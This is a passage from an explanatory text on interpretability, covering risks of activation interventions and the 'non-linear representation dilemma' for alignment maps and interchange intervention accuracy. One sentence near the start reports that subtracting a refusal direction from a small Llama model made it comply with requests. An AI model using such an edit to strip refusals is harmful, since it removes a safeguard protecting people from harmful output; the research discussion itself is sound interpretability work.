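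An unusual activation can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the property, which would make the property look more important than it is. Linear edits carry the same risk if the step is too large. When Billa subtracted a direction for refusing requests from a small Llama model, a moderate step made the model comply, but larger steps made it repeat itself. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking for a specific new output that the edit should produce. Li and colleagues checked for the legal moves of a new board, which a random disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly.

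### The non-linear representation dilemma

A more general form of intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes uninformative if researchers allow arbitrary non-linear maps. Their co-author Pimentel had earlier argued for choosing whichever probe scores highest.

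The test uses an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new variables. The researcher assigns some of these variables to an intermediate value in the algorithm, runs the network on two inputs, and copies the assigned variables from the second run into the first. Then φ⁻¹ converts the result back into activations, and the later layers compute the output. The edit succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of edits that succeed.

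Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with perfect accuracy exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- The network is injective at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

A rough intuition is that φ can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so φ can encode in the new variables which inputs took part in a swap. φ⁻¹ can then map any combination to activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, since such activations exist by the third assumption. This works even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate value.

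The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that any network can match any algorithm. The theorem still means that two quite different methods of solving a task could both pass the test perfectly on one network.

The experiments also included networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, the network receives four vectors and must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on a network with random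 weights.

Another task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't the giver. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, and only the two larger ones learn the task. Non-linear maps gave perfect accuracy for all four models when their weights were random.

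An untrained model cannot have implemented the algorithm, so its right answers must come from the map φ. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the model is as bad at the task as before. It gives the right answers only after a swap, when φ can determine the activations that later layers receive.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can learn such a map from limited data or whether it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Testing on new inputs therefore partly answers the theorem, but the problem remains because the experiments already used held-out examples of the same kind.

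However, the learned maps did not fit a third algorithm for the equality task. This algorithm copies the first vector as its intermediate step, and accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, since further experiments suggested that the activations do contain the vector.

Trained and untrained models also differ in how complex the map must be, much as representations differed in *Pareto Probing*. The largest Pythia model begins to learn the names task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. As with probes, there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much. Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but the conclusion then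 depends on the network storing its intermediate values linearly.

The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem because Li and colleagues trained their probe only to predict the board and used the legal moves as a separate test. Sutter and colleagues trained φ to make the network's output match the algorithm's, so a flexible map could learn whatever produced the right answers. Li and colleagues did choose the starting layer that gave the fewest errors, but choosing one layer leaves far less room to fit the output than training a map does.
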